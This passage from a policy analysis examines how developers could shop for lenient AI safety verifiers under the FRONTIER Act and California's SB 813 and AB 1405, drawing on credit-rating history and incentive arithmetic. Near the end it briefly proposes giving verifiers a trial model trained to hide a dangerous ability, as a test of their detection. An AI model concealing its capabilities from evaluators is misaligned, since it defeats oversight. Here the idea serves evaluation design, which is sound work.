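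The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many verifiers there were and how independent they were of the industry. The reports might reveal whether verifiers were gradually starting to favour the developers, but the office could only recommend changes.

The under secretary could also raise the amounts of computing, revenue and spending that bring a developer under the law, but could not lower them. A higher spending limit makes sense if inflation pushes up spending, but better methods let developers train dangerous models with less computing. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If future models reached the same abilities with a tenth as many, a developer that trained only such models would be exempt, and only Congress could bring it under the law.

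### Shopping for a lenient verifier

Each very large developer would choose its own verifier. The bill would not prevent a developer from asking several verifiers how they would judge its model before hiring one, or from replacing a verifier after an unwelcome report.

Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole model this kind of choice in *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006), where the owner of a technology decides which organisation will certify it. Some organisations care more about the owner's profits, others more about the users. Users know how lenient each organisation is, and adopt the technology only if the organisation's approval reassures them enough. The owner therefore picks the most lenient organisation whose approval will still persuade users to adopt the technology. Owners of less attractive technologies need a stricter organisation.

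In a hypothetical example, two AI models each have a value to the hospital that buys them, and that value is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range from harmful to helpful. The verifier learns each model's true value, but the hospital learns only whether the model passed.

| | Model with a good reputation | Model with a weaker reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Possible effect on the hospital | −£12 million to +£8 million | −£16 million to +£4 million |
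| Most lenient verifier the hospital trusts | Passes anything above −£8 million | Passes anything above −£4 million |
| Chance of passing with that verifier | 80% | 40% |
| Chance with a verifier that passes only beneficial models | 40% | 20% |

In both cases, half of the models that pass the lenient verifier's test harm the hospital. The hospital still buys because it breaks even on average.

Only the customers' distrust keeps the verifiers from being even more lenient. This restraint would be weak for AI, because the victims of an attack may not be the developer's customers. A legal duty to hire a verifier weakens it further, because the developer then needs a certificate by law, even if no customer believes it. The most lenient licensed verifier could end up setting the threshold for every developer.

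The companies wouldn't have to agree on anything to get this result, so antitrust law probably couldn't prevent it.

### The credit-rating agencies

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors originally paid for the ratings, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after Standard & Poor's made the change. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher. Once both charged issuers, the difference disappeared because Standard & Poor's ratings had risen. They rose for bonds that promised larger fees or had lower credit quality, where an agency had more to gain from being generous.

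In 1975 American regulators also began using ratings from recognised agencies to decide how much capital brokers needed. After that, a good rating was worth money even to an investor who doubted it. The same would be true of a verifier's certificate if the law required companies to have one.

More competition seems to have made credit ratings worse. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied the growth of a third agency, Fitch. As Fitch gained market share, its two older rivals gave higher ratings, and those ratings predicted defaults less accurately. Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that were changing in other ways, so the study is weaker evidence than an experiment, but regulatory markets need competition to have the opposite effect.

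The mortgage crisis showed how much damage this could do. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated for Congress, reported in 2011 that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. This was partly because the agencies relied on models that badly underestimated how far house prices could fall. But issuers could also collect preliminary opinions and hire the agency that offered the best rating, so agencies that erred towards optimism took business from those that erred towards pessimism.

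AI verifiers would face even stronger pressure, because only a few companies are likely to meet the bill's definition of a very large developer. If six developers shared four verifiers, the average verifier would have 1.5 clients, and losing one might put it out of business.

### California's two laws

California already has laws on verifiers, SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. Accounts of SB 813 conflict because legislators changed it so much. The January 2026 draft would have created a California AI Standards and Safety Commission. A California Assembly analysis of a later draft still described the commission and mentioned assessments against an "advanced safety standard". GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which contains neither the commission nor the standard, but the summary above that text still describes the commission.

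According to that summary, the commission would have designated verifiers, adopted regulations and charged fees to cover its costs. The commission might have grown into a public body that set thresholds. The enacted law instead gives the work to the existing Government Operations Agency, which must publish its criteria for verifiers by 1 January 2028. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and metrics, and the agency doesn't have to set a minimum threshold.

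The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards. This gives the companies a role in choosing the standards for their own verifiers, and the law doesn't limit the companies' share of the seats.

Hiring a verifier is voluntary under SB 813, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill. Developers may pay verifiers market rates if the payment doesn't depend on the result. If a model causes harm, a court may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence. An early draft from 2025 would have given developers with a certificate a defence against some lawsuits. That would have encouraged developers to get certificates, but also made a lenient verifier much more valuable.

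AB 1405 covers auditors who check the controls that AI companies need to comply with state law. From 2029 they must register with the agency, which can investigate complaints and remove offenders. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows how the bill's rules on job moves between auditors and companies changed in the legislature. Earlier versions banned auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. Under the final law, they may not negotiate for or accept such a job during the audit, but can do so the day after it ends. The law kept a 12-month wait for people moving from a company to an auditor if they had a material role in the work under audit.

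The auditor gives its report to the company, and the law doesn't require anyone to send the state a copy. State officials might therefore never learn that a company had received a bad report and then hired another auditor.

Newsom issued an executive order later in September to speed up the work. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that the criteria for verifiers are now due by 1 May 2027 and the main work on the registry by 1 December 2027. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, quoted by MLex (2026), called the two laws a first step towards requiring audits.

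### The November recommendations and Illinois

The next step may come from a report that Newsom released on 18 November with advice from four outside experts, including Hadfield. Under its recommendations, the state would set mandatory baseline standards for companies, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Licensed verifiers would turn these standards into tests and give state regulators their unredacted findings (UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). Officials could also order the immediate shutdown of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic threat. The recommendations are not law and would need the legislature's approval.

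| | FRONTIER Act | SB 813 and AB 1405 | November recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Federal bill | California law | Advice to California's legislature |
| Developers must hire a verifier | Yes, the very large ones | No | Yes, major developers |
| Who sets the threshold | The developer, subject to the verifier's judgement | No threshold required | The state sets baseline standards, and verifiers write the tests |
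| Who chooses the verifier | The developer | The developer | Possibly the state |
| Who must get the findings | The government and the developer together | The developer, for audits under AB 1405 | State regulators, without redactions |

The recommendations address the problem of lenient verifiers. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California could revoke a verifier's licence for lack of independence or expertise, and would consider assigning verifiers to developers itself. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. METR is one of the best-known evaluators, so newer and poorer ones probably feel more of this pressure.

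Another recommendation is that California fund a public computing service through a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay their auditors. This could discourage thorough testing. A 10 per cent surcharge would add $500,000 to the price of a $5 million assessment but only $50,000 to that of a $500,000 one. A fixed yearly charge on each developer would raise the same money without making cheaper assessments more attractive.

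The FRONTIER Act would probably prevent California from adopting most of this. It would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers about catastrophic-risk disclosures, independent verification or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the clause is aimed at state laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which requires audits. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the clause covers duties that already exist.

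Losing Illinois's approach would matter if federal verifiers turned out to be lenient, because a state audit could expose them. But requiring audits helps prevent lax thresholds only if the auditor may criticise the threshold as well as check that the company followed it.

### Can licensing rules stop the shopping?

Revocation works only if lenient verifiers expect officials to catch them. Suppose a lenient verdict earns a verifier an extra $2 million and its licence is worth $20 million. It will be strict only if leniency carries more than a 10 per cent chance of losing the licence. If officials wait for a disaster and the chance of one is 1 per cent, the verifier profits from leniency. If they repeat a fifth of all assessments and recognise three quarters of the lax ones they repeat, the chance of losing the licence rises to 15 per cent, which is enough to make leniency unprofitable.

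The FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary order extra assessments to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. But the bill doesn't require a minimum number of repeat assessments, and a second verifier may hesitate to criticise the first if it expects the first to review its work next. A government testing team would be a better choice to repeat assessments.

Officials may also be reluctant to revoke a licence when there are few verifiers. In 2015 the SEC found that Standard & Poor's had misled investors about how it rated certain commercial mortgage securities. It suspended the agency from rating that type of security for a year but did not revoke its registration. An AI regulator with four verifiers, each holding unfinished assessments, would face a similar choice. Smaller penalties, such as a six-month ban on new clients, would be easier to impose.

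Having the government assign verifiers, as in the Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors, would directly stop companies from shopping for a lenient one. The US Senate voted in 2010 for a board that would assign credit rating agencies to rate complex securities. The final law replaced the plan with a study, and the SEC never created the board.

Assigning verifiers to developers also removes the competition that was supposed to improve the tests. The government could restore some of it by giving every verifier the same trial model, trained to hide a dangerous ability, and assigning more work to those that find it. Verifiers would then compete on how well they detect dangers instead of how lenient they are with developers. But they could still set different thresholds, so a developer's result might depend on which verifier it was assigned.

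A common minimum would limit this unfairness. Suppose three licensed verifiers each use a different one of the three illustrative marks for the British cyberattack test. The developer of the April version of Mythos Preview would hire the verifier that used "half of attempts completed", because that is the only mark the model stayed below. If the government made "any completed attack" the minimum, that verifier would have to tighten its mark or lose its licence, and choosing between verifiers would no longer help the developer.

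But the companies would then lobby whoever set the minimum, so the government would again have the problem of a single standard-setter. The verifiers would also probably converge on the minimum, because stricter verifiers would lose clients, so the public's protection would depend on the body that set it.

### When several verifiers are safer than one body

The effect of adding verifiers depends on who chooses between them. Suppose each verifier independently has a 20 per cent chance of being lenient enough to pass a dangerous model and a 10 per cent chance of being strict enough to fail a harmless one.

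| Rule | Dangerous model passes, with 3 verifiers | Dangerous model passes, with 5 verifiers | Harmless model fails, with 3 verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer chooses one verifier | 49% | 67% | 0.1% |
| The government assigns one at random | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| The government assigns two, and both must pass the model | 4% | 4% | 19% |

A single standards body with the same weaknesses would match the second row. Having several verifiers is less safe than having that one body if developers choose which to use, and adding more verifiers makes it worse, because a developer needs to find only one lenient verifier. Having several is much safer if two have to agree to pass a model, but more harmless models would then wrongly fail. A third verifier could reduce those errors by settling disagreements.

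Having several verifiers helps less if they all rely on the same company data or test software, as is also true of the members of a single board. The government could therefore require at least one of the two verifiers to write its own held-out tests.

Having several verifiers makes collusion harder if developers can't choose between them. Companies that wanted a lax result would have to win over most of the verifiers, because they wouldn't know which would get the next model. With a single body, they would need only enough votes on one board. Officials could also compare the verifiers' results, which they can't do with a single body. If four verifiers rated the same trial model as dangerous and the fifth passed it, officials would know to examine the fifth.

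A single body is better than several verifiers at setting the threshold, because it can hear from everyone the threshold affects, publish one set of reasons and apply the same mark to every developer. It may be best to divide the work, with a public or unaffiliated body setting the minimum and verifiers assigned by the government testing models against it. Verifiers could still propose better tests, which the body could adopt for everyone. If a legislature were willing only to create verifiers and let developers choose among them, it would do better to license none until it had also set a minimum, because licensing a verifier would give any lenient verdict the government's approval.
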